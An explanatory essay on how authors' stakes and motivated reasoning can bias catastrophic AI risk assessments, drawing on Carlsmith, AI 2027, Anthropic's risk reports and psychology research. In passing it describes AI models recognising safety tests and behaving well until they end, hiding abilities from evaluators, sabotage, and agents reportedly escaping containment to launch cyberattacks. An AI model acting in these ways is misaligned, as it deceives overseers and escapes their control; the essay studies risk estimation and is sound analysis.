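# Designing AI risk assessments that resist their authors' prior commitments

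## Catastrophic AI risk assessments and the people who write them

A catastrophic AI risk assessment estimates how likely artificial intelligence is to cause harm on the largest scale, and by what routes. One route is that someone makes a weapon of mass destruction with an AI model's help. Another is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The most extreme outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Governments, companies and charities use these assessments when deciding whether to release a model, pass a law or fund a line of research.

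Estimates of catastrophic AI risk vary widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Many of the people who produce such estimates had a stake in the answer before they weighed the evidence, such as a salary, shares, a moral cause, a public reputation or a circle of friends who all agree. Such a stake is a prior commitment, whichever answer it favours, and anyone who writes a risk assessment while holding one is a committed author.

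### The forms an assessment takes

Some authors estimate risk by breaking an argument into steps and assigning a probability to each. The best-known example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to come true by 2070, from the feasibility of AI systems that plan and act strategically to humanity's permanent loss of power to them, and gave each a probability. The product was about 5%, and Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% the following year. A reader who disagrees can identify the step they dispute and substitute their own probability.

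A scenario forecast describes a dated sequence of future events. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes how they expected superhuman AI to arrive and what would follow. They based it on extrapolated trends, wargames, expert feedback, Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI and their own forecasting records. Their group has since published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which *AISN #77* reported in July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A scenario is vivid and its early events are easy to check, but it is a poor guide to the overall probability of catastrophe because a long chain of specific events is very unlikely to happen exactly as written.

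Surveys and panels usually report the median of their participants' estimates. In one study that Lohn cites, the median superforecaster (a generalist with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments) gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%. Using the median keeps one eccentric answer from skewing the result, but it doesn't correct for organisers recruiting from a lopsided pool.

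Developers write about themselves. A risk report is a document in which an AI developer argues how large the catastrophic risk from its own models is, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, is a full-length case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covered four dangers:

| Danger | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model inside an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
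| Automated research that speeds up whole technical fields | Very low |
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

For each danger, Anthropic considered both how much its own models add to the risk from other developers' models and what the risk would be if every developer behaved as it does. It gave its ratings in words, without probabilities, which makes them hard to score later. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment, meaning models acting against what their developers intend, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Axios attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a slightly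 different explanation, that the company's argument still supported "very low" but it chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown.

Official syntheses summarise the science for governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations and gives no overall probability of loss of control. According to the report, current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, and some experts find such scenarios implausible while others take the possibility of human extinction seriously. In July 2026, a United Nations panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a second synthesis, its *Preliminary Report*. Its central warning is that safeguards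 are not keeping pace with capabilities.

### What the authors stand to gain or lose

Safety researchers and campaign groups have built careers, donor lists and friendships on the view that the danger is real. Convincing evidence that it is small would be awkward for them, even though it would be good news for the world. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 in what Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a dramatic split, and then founded the organisation that publishes the scenarios. In October 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are senior advisers to it, signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's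 speech at the UN Security Council*), which is much stronger language than that of the February synthesis. But he was also describing AI agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks in the intervening months, so the evidence may account for the change.

Developers and their staff have revenue and often equity at risk, because a high rating can oblige a company to delay a product or pay for more safeguards. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed their own employer's models and found the risk very low. Two internal reviewers and one outside organisation checked the work. In the February report Anthropic went further and judged that its continued development of AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do useful things, a conclusion that mainly benefits Anthropic itself.

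Sceptical academics have a published record to defend. Yann LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI as an existential threat was nonsense. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, so he had both his employer's interest and his own reputation tied to that view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that superintelligence is the wrong frame for policy. Each new publication makes it harder for a sceptic to change their mind, as it does for someone who has called for a halt to AI development.

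Funders matter because they decide which of these people can do the work full time. A charity that has funded safety research for years looks far-sighted if the risk is large, while an investor in an AI developer would prefer the risk to be small, or at least manageable.

None of this shows that anyone is arguing in bad faith. People often acquire a commitment because they looked at the evidence first, and a list of their interests isn't enough to distinguish a biased judgment from an honest strong opinion. The same incentive can also explain opposite answers. A developer might play down risk to protect sales, or exaggerate it because a dangerous product sounds powerful. In such cases, identifying the incentive does little to show which answer is wrong.

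### Three terms from probability

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. An evaluator who thinks one in ten models of some type has a hidden dangerous tendency has a prior of 10% that the next such model has one.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the model passes a safety test. The evaluator thinks a safe model would pass 90% of the time and a dangerous one 60% of the time, since models can sometimes recognise a test and behave well until it ends. For the claim that the model is dangerous, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.6 divided by 0.9, or two-thirds. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by two-thirds gives 2 to 27, so the evaluator's probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 7%. A colleague with the same prior who trusts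 the test more, and thinks a dangerous model would pass only 9% of the time, gets a ratio of one-tenth and ends up near 1%.

Carlsmith gave 65% to the first step of the argument, that the relevant kind of AI becomes feasible by 2070. The second step, that there will be strong incentives to build it, has a conditional probability of 80%, meaning 80% if the AI is feasible. The chance of both is 0.65 times 0.80, or 52%. Small disagreements about each step compound quickly in a chain like this. Someone who gives each of six steps 90% ends up at 53%, while someone who gives each 60% ends up below 5%.

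Lohn thinks that asking for a single probability is often a mistake, because in this field ignorance outweighs randomness. The brief's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those faces, one in three is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star, but all you know is that at least one of the six faces has a star and at most four do. The "concerned" group's 25% is ambiguous in the same way. It could come from someone whose evidence amounts to 25% for catastrophe and 75% against, with no ignorance, or from someone whose evidence amounts to 0.1% for and 0.3% against, with the remaining 99.6% ignorance. Lohn therefore wants experts to state separately how strong the evidence is on each side. That would make estimates easier to interpret and might show that some of the factor of 250 comes from people answering different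 questions, but it would not show whose reading of the evidence was right.

### Why mistakes go uncorrected

A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" every day for a year can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. Forecasts of existential catastrophe can't be checked this way, because there is at most one trial. The sceptics described at the start gave a 99.9% chance that the century would end without a catastrophe, and the concerned group gave 75%. If the century does end without one, the likelihood ratio in the sceptics' favour is only 1.33, so an observer who began undecided between the two groups would end up favouring the sceptics by 57% to 43%. If a catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to weigh the evidence, which would favour the concerned group by 250 to 1.

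Forecasters do get some feedback on nearer questions. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project graded their own predictions for 2025 from *AI 2027*. FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company, had studied the group's models before publication and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive. According to FutureSearch, the *AI 2027* team moved towards that view during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back in early 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the group's expected dates slightly earlier still. So people with strong public positions do revise them, in both directions, when the questions resolve. But these revisions concern when very capable AI will arrive, and they barely test estimates of the chance that it then causes a catastrophe.

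Much of the relevant evidence is private. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep private much of what they know about training problems and internal test results, and that leading companies have stronger systems in-house than the public can use. Anthropic removed some passages from its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) because they could help people misuse AI and others because they were commercially sensitive, though it showed its reviewers the full text. Access to private material can change a reviewer's conclusion. METR, an outside evaluator that saw non-public material, judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a system more capable than its best public one, which it had been using internally and had no plans to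 release. Zvi writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have asked for an external review of that report and had not.

The evidence that does become public often supports more than one interpretation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed published experiments and graded them on whether they measured what they set out to measure and whether the results would hold elsewhere. It rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak, but attributed that rating to the immaturity of evaluation science and explicitly warned against reading it as a finding of low risk, so both sceptics and campaigners can fairly quote from it. The evidence has become harder to interpret as models have improved. Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment than in earlier ones because its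 most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios quotes the report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that by the time clearer evidence arrives, it may be too late to act on it.

The field is also small, so the same people often work on several of these assessments. Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Lifland, of *AI 2027*, informally reviewed the international report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed it for industry. Kapoor helped write it and Narayanan advised. Holden Karnofsky, a co-author of Anthropic's pilot report, had earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research. This overlap has a benefit, since a synthesis that has to satisfy both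 Hinton and Narayanan is harder to bias than one written by either camp alone. But a reviewer who may need a grant, a job or a favourable review from the author next year has reasons to soften criticism, and few outsiders know enough to object.

Events provide so little correction that it has to come from the way people write the assessment. It is hard to know which procedures make an assessment more accurate, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to test them against. Most of the evidence has to come from settings where the answers become known, such as intelligence analysis, forecasting tournaments and laboratory studies of judgment, and from the few AI questions that resolve within months or years.

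## Motivated reasoning, strong opinions and value judgments

Critics often attribute a risk assessment's extreme conclusion to its author's commitments. They may be right, but the author may instead have started from a strong opinion formed honestly on earlier evidence, or may agree with the critics about the probability of disaster and disagree about which mistake would be worse. A procedure for reducing bias must distinguish bias from honest opinions and openly stated value judgments, which it should leave alone.

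Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish for a conclusion changes how a person seeks, weighs or interprets evidence. In the standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished the wish to be accurate, whatever the answer, from the wish to reach a particular answer, which she called a directional goal. The definition above covers only directional goals. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that one person can have both kinds of goal at once. For example, a safety team at an AI developer may sincerely want to know whether its model is dangerous and also want the launch to go ahead.

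In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias enters when they recall facts and rules of inference that support it, without noticing that they would have recalled different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result. A motivated risk assessment can therefore consist entirely of true statements and sensible arguments. Its worst faults may be omissions that never occurred to the author, and the author's own sense of having been fair is not evidence that there are none.

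An honest strong prior is a probability close to 0% or 100% that someone reached by weighing earlier evidence as well as they could. It can look just like motivated reasoning, and telling them apart takes a careful experiment. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men presumably had the same prior beliefs about caffeine, but they showed no such difference. Women showed it only when the article described the health risk as serious, so their doubt came from having a personal stake in the claim rather than from their priors.

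A value judgment about error is a view on how bad a false alarm would be compared with missing a real danger. It has no bearing on how likely the danger is.

### Where bias enters the arithmetic

Suppose one reader gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 20% and another gives it 0.1%. Both judge a new experimental result to be five times as probable in a world where the catastrophe is coming as in one where it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 5. The first reader's odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of 56%. The second reader's odds rise from 1:999 to 5:999, a probability of 0.5%.

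The two readers began 20 percentage points apart and end 55 points apart. Neither is biased, because both took the result to mean the same thing and multiplied their odds by the same number. If more independent results of the same strength arrive, the gap keeps growing for a while before it closes. After three results in total, the readers are at 97% and 11%, and after six, both are above 90%.

Bias enters when the likelihood ratio someone assigns to a result depends on whether they welcome it. Suppose ten results of equal strength come in, five pointing towards catastrophe and five away from it, so that they should cancel out. A campaigner who starts at a 20% probability of catastrophe gives each alarming result its proper ratio of 5, but gives each reassuring one a ratio of 1/2 instead of 1/5. The campaigner ends at 96%. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and underweights the alarming results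 to the same degree ends near 0.001%, so the same balanced evidence has made both of them more certain.

The test for bias is whether a person would have given the result the same weight if it had come out the other way. You can learn much less from how extreme their opinion is. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 6,181 people in the US changed their political beliefs when shown evidence. The researchers disagreed beforehand about who would be most rigid, and designed the studies together. People with more extreme politics changed their beliefs less, but the association was very small and didn't appear on every measure. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 of a standard deviation, which is too little to matter when judging an individual.

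### When distrust of a study is reasonable

This test is difficult to apply because real studies don't come with likelihood ratios. Readers have to judge how good a study is, and its findings are part of the evidence. Similarly, most people would doubt a thermometer that read 60°C in a living room.

In a 1993 study, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler tested 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences and 195 practising scientists. Both groups rated research as better when its results agreed with what they already believed. Some of this tendency may be good reasoning rather than bias.

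Two readers can judge a study's method very differently without either making a mistake. For example, one reader might be 95% sure that a certain AI model hides its abilities from evaluators, while another puts the probability at 5%. A study then reports that the model hides nothing. Before seeing the result, both readers thought there was a 50% chance that the study was sound. They also agreed that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and an unsound one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the first reader should now put the chance that the study was sound at 22%, and the second should put it at 63%.

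But both readers should give the result the same weight when they update on the claim. The result was 2.3 times as probable if the model hides nothing as if it hides something, so the first reader should come down from 95% to 89% and the second from 5% to 2%. A tempting error is to mark the study down because of its result and then treat the low mark as a further reason to discount the result. This counts the prior twice, and a reader who starts at 95% will use a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2.3. Outsiders will struggle to spot the error because the written criticism of the study may be fair.

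Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the same problem affects experiments that try to detect motivated reasoning. In one common design, researchers describe the same methods to every participant but give some a politically welcome result and others an unwelcome one. In another, they attribute the same information to a friendly party or a hostile one. Switching the result also changes how well it fits with participants' other beliefs. And a party's endorsement is information about a policy, at least to someone who thinks that party usually gets things right. A difference between the groups is therefore not enough to show that participants' wishes caused it.

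### What the experiments found

The best-known experiment is in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't, along with criticisms of both. Each side thought better of the study that agreed with it, which psychologists call biased assimilation. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had become more in favour of the death penalty, by 1.5 points on a scale from −8 to 8, and opponents said they had become more opposed, by 1.7 points.

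Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got much the same pattern. These are the average ratings of how well the researchers had conducted each study, on the same scale:

| Readers | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, replication | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, replication | −0.6 | 2.3 |

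Guess and Coppock nevertheless think Lord and colleagues were wrong to conclude that people moved apart. Lord and colleagues gave everyone both studies, so they had no control group, and they asked students how much their views had changed instead of measuring the views before and after. Replications that measured the change directly found no polarization. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence on each side, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they had read. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that genuine polarization happens, but infrequently.

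Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even genuine polarization doesn't prove bias. Suppose an AI model passes a safety test. A reader who trusts the test becomes less worried. Another reader becomes more worried, because they think dangerous models recognise tests and take more care over them than safe models do. Both readers have drawn the right conclusion given their other beliefs.

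People reliably grade unwelcome studies more harshly, but their views usually still shift in the direction of the evidence. The honest readers in the example of the secretive model would behave in roughly the same way. People could still be biased, because their views may shift too little.

Other experiments show more clearly how a bias might work. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and tried harder to refute them. Extra checking of surprising claims is sensible up to a point. In a long risk assessment, though, it means the author finds most of the flaws in unwelcome studies and misses similar flaws in welcome ones.

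Moral offence can also affect how people judge research. Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015), in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, had 101 people read short reports of invented studies, some supporting morally offensive hypotheses and some supporting neutral ones. The readers rated the offensive studies as less well conducted, giving them 3.4 out of 5 against 3.8 for the neutral ones. In a further experiment, paying people to be accurate didn't remove the effect. Colombo and colleagues chose hypotheses that seemed about equally implausible, so that offence would be the main difference, but the matching was loose. Students in a pilot study found one neutral hypothesis, that regular breakfasts help people keep a healthy weight, far more believable than any of the others. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore come from differences in plausibility.

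*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reports the experiments that bear most directly on committed authors. Little and Nunnari avoided the problem of unknown likelihood ratios by changing only the order in which people learned things. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule reaches the same conclusion regardless of that order. If a wish distorts how people read information, their conclusions should depend on whether they had the wish before they started reading.

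In the first experiment, participants considered real US ballot propositions. They learned which party's politicians supported each one, either before or after they read a reason for or against it. An endorsement from their own party raised support by about 12 percentage points compared with one from the other party, but the order made no detectable difference. In the second, 1,500 participants were randomly assigned to write an argument for or against a proposition. Those assigned to argue for it ended up more favourable to it than those assigned to argue against it. The gap was about 7 points among participants who learned their side only after reading the evidence, and nearly 12 points among those who knew it beforehand.

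The additional 5 points or so are the best estimate here of how much a motive affects the way people read evidence. Little and Nunnari think motivated reasoning about politics is less common than people suppose, and suggest that it may be concentrated among those who argue for a living, such as activists and politicians. People who write risk assessments are often in that group. The effect on them could be much larger, because they have usually known their side for years, while the participants had known theirs for a few minutes. It could also be smaller, since they know the subject and the participants mostly didn't.

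### Whether expertise protects

One influential experiment suggested that numerical skill makes motivated reasoning worse. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 US adults a small table of results from an imaginary study. Some participants read that the study tested a new skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, against 84% of the other patients, but someone who looks only at the 223 may easily conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same kind of table presented as crime figures from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

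"Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" reports an experiment in which participants interpreted the same numbers, presented either as results from a skin cream trial or as data on whether banning concealed handguns in public reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did much better on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suits their side.

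Later studies have supported only part of this. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports that several teams have found worse performance on the political version of the task. In one study it cites, 69% of people got the answer right when it suited their politics and 51% when it didn't. But most attempts to find extra bias among numerate people have failed, with one exception from 2022.

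*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* reported an early failure to replicate the effect. In emails reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Kahan objected that the new study differed from the original in its design and in the size and make-up of its sample. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, then tested a large probability sample of Americans and again did not find the effect. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper from 2024, notes that this study took the complaints about earlier replications into account. Numeracy probably helps people get the right answer without making them more or less partisan.

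Gustafsson and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias, using a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation helped only slightly, but putting the percentages in the table helped a lot. Risk assessors can do the same with any evidence that reduces to a few numbers, though much of the evidence about loss of control doesn't.

Scientific training doesn't fully protect against motivated reasoning either. Koehler's practising scientists favoured agreeable results, as the students did, though the effect was smaller when they judged specific features of a study than when they gave an overall verdict. That is a reason to ask reviewers about the sample, the controls and the measurements separately. Kahan, interviewed in Discover Magazine's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, says that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to motivated reasoning.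 If Kunda is right about how it works, expertise could help a motivated person defend a preferred conclusion, because experts have more facts and methodological objections to draw on. The numeracy studies are a reason not to assume that it does.

Wanting to be accurate helps in some conditions. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others thought more carefully and made fewer errors, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. In one experiment the expectation made judgments worse, because people thought harder about irrelevant details and gave them weight.

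Experts also can't count on noticing their own bias. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Their participants rated themselves as less prone to various common biases than the average American. Most participants who had rated themselves above their peers stood by those ratings even after reading that people tend to do this. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability had at least as strong a blind spot as everyone else.

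Kunda's account explains why introspection is so unhelpful. People can inspect the arguments they came up with, but not the search that found those arguments and missed others. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto, 2018) pooled experiments on partisan bias and found similar amounts among liberals and conservatives, who are generally unaware of it. Even an author's sincere statement that they have considered their biases and set them aside is therefore very weak evidence that they have.

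### Which mistake would be worse

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People should want far more confidence before they call the drug safe. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

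Suppose a warning would avert the danger if it is real, and missing a real danger is *k* times as bad as raising a false alarm. If the probability of the danger is *p*, the expected loss is *pk* from staying silent and 1 − *p* from warning. Warning is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). When *k* is 99, the threshold is 1%.

The two readers who ended at 56% and 0.5% would then disagree about whether to warn. If they thought a missed catastrophe was 499 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.2% and both would issue the warning, although their probabilities differ by more than a hundredfold. People can agree on the probability and still disagree about the warning. Someone who thinks there is a 95% chance that nothing will happen can issue a warning without exaggerating or contradicting themselves.

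The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and leave the decisions to the people who have to act, because the same finding may serve many purposes. A vaccine that might contain live virus, for example, could be meant for children or for animals. This is good advice for risk assessments, since the same error would have very different consequences for a government, an insurer and an AI developer. Reporting probabilities would also make the assessments easier to score. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and objected that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the hypothesis that the probability is right.

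In 2000, Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's side of the argument by examining decisions that scientists make long before they report anything. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists disagreed about how to classify some slides of rat liver. Classifying the borderline cases as malignant rather than benign makes a false alarm more likely and a missed danger less likely. AI evaluators face similar choices when they decide whether an ambiguous answer counts as deception, or whether to discard a test run in which the software failed. By the time they report a probability, they have already made many small judgments about which error to risk, so no author can completely achieve Jeffrey's separation, though it is worth attempting.

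Douglas's solution is to restrict how scientists use values. A value plays a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice. Douglas accepts this when scientists decide what to study or refuse to run a cruel experiment, but not when they decide what is true. Values play an indirect role when scientists use them to help decide how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of an error. Douglas thinks this role is legitimate throughout science.

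Suppose an author believes that the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Values play an indirect role if the author publishes an urgent warning because a missed catastrophe would be so terrible, and a direct role if the author writes 20% because nobody will pay attention to 5%. Similarly, a company can argue openly that false alarms are harmful and that it wants strong evidence before it calls a model dangerous. But if it writes "very low" because "moderate" would delay the launch, it is basing its estimate on what it wants rather than on evidence. Colombo and colleagues quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's point that the ethical consequences of believing something can't supply new information about its probability.

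The two roles are easy to confuse in practice. Douglas would not object to the caution that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating to "low" in August 2026. Jeffrey would have wanted the estimate and the caution reported separately, which seems better because readers who weigh errors differently could then apply their own level of caution. Whichever way authors lean, the harm from a missed danger can justify a lower threshold for a warning, but not a larger likelihood ratio for alarming evidence.

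### Whether to discount an advocate

Readers often discount an author's conclusion because the author is an advocate. Philosophers call this reasoning a circumstantial ad hominem because it addresses the author's situation rather than the argument. It is not always a fallacy, but it depends on several premises.

A charge of motivated reasoning requires the author to have a stake, which is usually easy to establish. It is harder to tell whether the stake came before the belief. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, have written against the case for AI doom. When a critic said that their business model made them hard to trust, one founder answered that they had argued for these views in public well before they had a company to profit from. This reply is relevant but incomplete, because a person can form a belief honestly and later acquire a stake in keeping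 it.

Stakes of this kind must also shift judgments. Little and Nunnari's second experiment supports this, as does research on funding and allegiance. But an average effect doesn't show that the stake shifted a particular judgment. To show that, a critic needs evidence from the assessment itself, such as a stricter standard for unwelcome studies than for the rest.

A likelihood ratio can show how much to discount a campaigner's verdict. Suppose a campaigner would call an AI model dangerous 95% of the time if it was dangerous and 60% of the time if it wasn't. Their verdict of "dangerous" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, while the same verdict from an impartial assessor who is right 80% of the time in either case has a ratio of 4. The campaigner's verdict deserves less weight, but it is still weak evidence of danger. A reader who ignores it completely should return to their own prior,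 and not treat the verdict as evidence that the model is safe.

Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether results for and against a researcher's own theory should carry the same weight. On these numbers, they shouldn't. A verdict of "safe" from the campaigner would be eight times as probable for a safe model as for a dangerous one, which makes it twice as informative as the same verdict from the impartial assessor. The same goes for a developer who reports that its own model is dangerous.

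An author's motives matter mainly when readers have to take the author's word for something. Readers can check an argument that is laid out in full, and a valid argument is no weaker for coming from someone with shares in the company. Most risk assessments include their reasoning, but readers must still trust the author about unpublished test results and about what was left out, so that is mostly where the author's motives should lower their confidence.

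The charge of motivated reasoning can be made against either side. Others in the argument about Mechanize pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, depends on donors who share that fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, has said that he once received a gift of cryptocurrency intended partly to leave him free to change his mind. That weakens the financial explanation for his views but not the social one, since money can't replace friends or a reputation. A reader who discounts a developer's "very low" risk estimate because of its revenue should be ready to discount a campaign group's "high" estimate because of its donors, unless there is evidence that one stake distorts judgment more than the other. A reader who makes this adjustment only for authors they already disagree with is weighing evidence by whether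 they like it.

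## Where commitments enter an assessment and how far they shift it

How much to discount a committed author's assessment depends on how much discretion the work allows and how far people with a stake in the result tend to shift it when they have that discretion. A risk assessor makes many choices before reaching a number, and most of them are defensible either way.

### From the question to the wording

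How an assessment defines catastrophe can largely determine its estimate. The field's most influential definitions come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that these treat any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a fair and stable civilisation that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe. An author who adopts the definition will report a higher probability than someone with identical beliefs about AI who counts only extinction. Carlsmith, who asked about catastrophe by 2070, noted that a later date would also raise the estimate. Someone who wants a smaller number can ask about the next five years, or about one company's current model.

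Commitments enter next through the list of threats. Carlsmith counted only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power nobody meant them to have, and left out those in which AI hands power to the wrong people. Leaving a threat out of a total gives it a probability of zero. Adding overlapping threats can inflate the total. Five routes to disaster at 3% each come to 14% if they are independent, but to only 3% if all five would happen in the same circumstances.

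Authors also decide how to split the argument into steps. A long list of conditions that must all hold tends to make an outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is catastrophe or survival.

When gathering evidence, an evaluator who hopes for reassurance can run the standard tests once and make little effort to draw out a model's worst behaviour, while one who hopes for alarm can build hundreds of contrived scenarios and publish the most frightening transcript. Both would be reporting true results. Authors also rely on sources close to them. Carlsmith's figure for when powerful AI becomes feasible drew partly on investigations by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time.

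The choice of experts can affect an estimate more than what the experts know. If every member of the "concerned" group answers 25% and every one of the "skeptics" answers 0.1%, a panel of six concerned experts and five skeptics has a median of 25%. Replacing one concerned expert with a skeptic lowers the median to 0.1%. A developer can poll its own employees, as Anthropic did in a flawed staff survey, and a campaign group can poll people who attend safety conferences. The wording of the question also matters. Lohn expects experts to give a higher figure when asked for the probability of a catastrophe than when asked how certain they are that one will occur.

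The analyst must then combine the experts' answers. If five experts say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, the mean is 15%, the median is 5% and the geometric mean is 3.5%. All three are reasonable ways to average. An analyst can also weight experts by reliability. In one of Lohn's examples, an expert is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of the opposite. An analyst who considers this expert only 30% reliable cuts those figures to 6% and 24% and records the other 70% as ignorance. An author who applies such a discount only to opponents can shift the combined estimate in either direction while still quoting every expert accurately.

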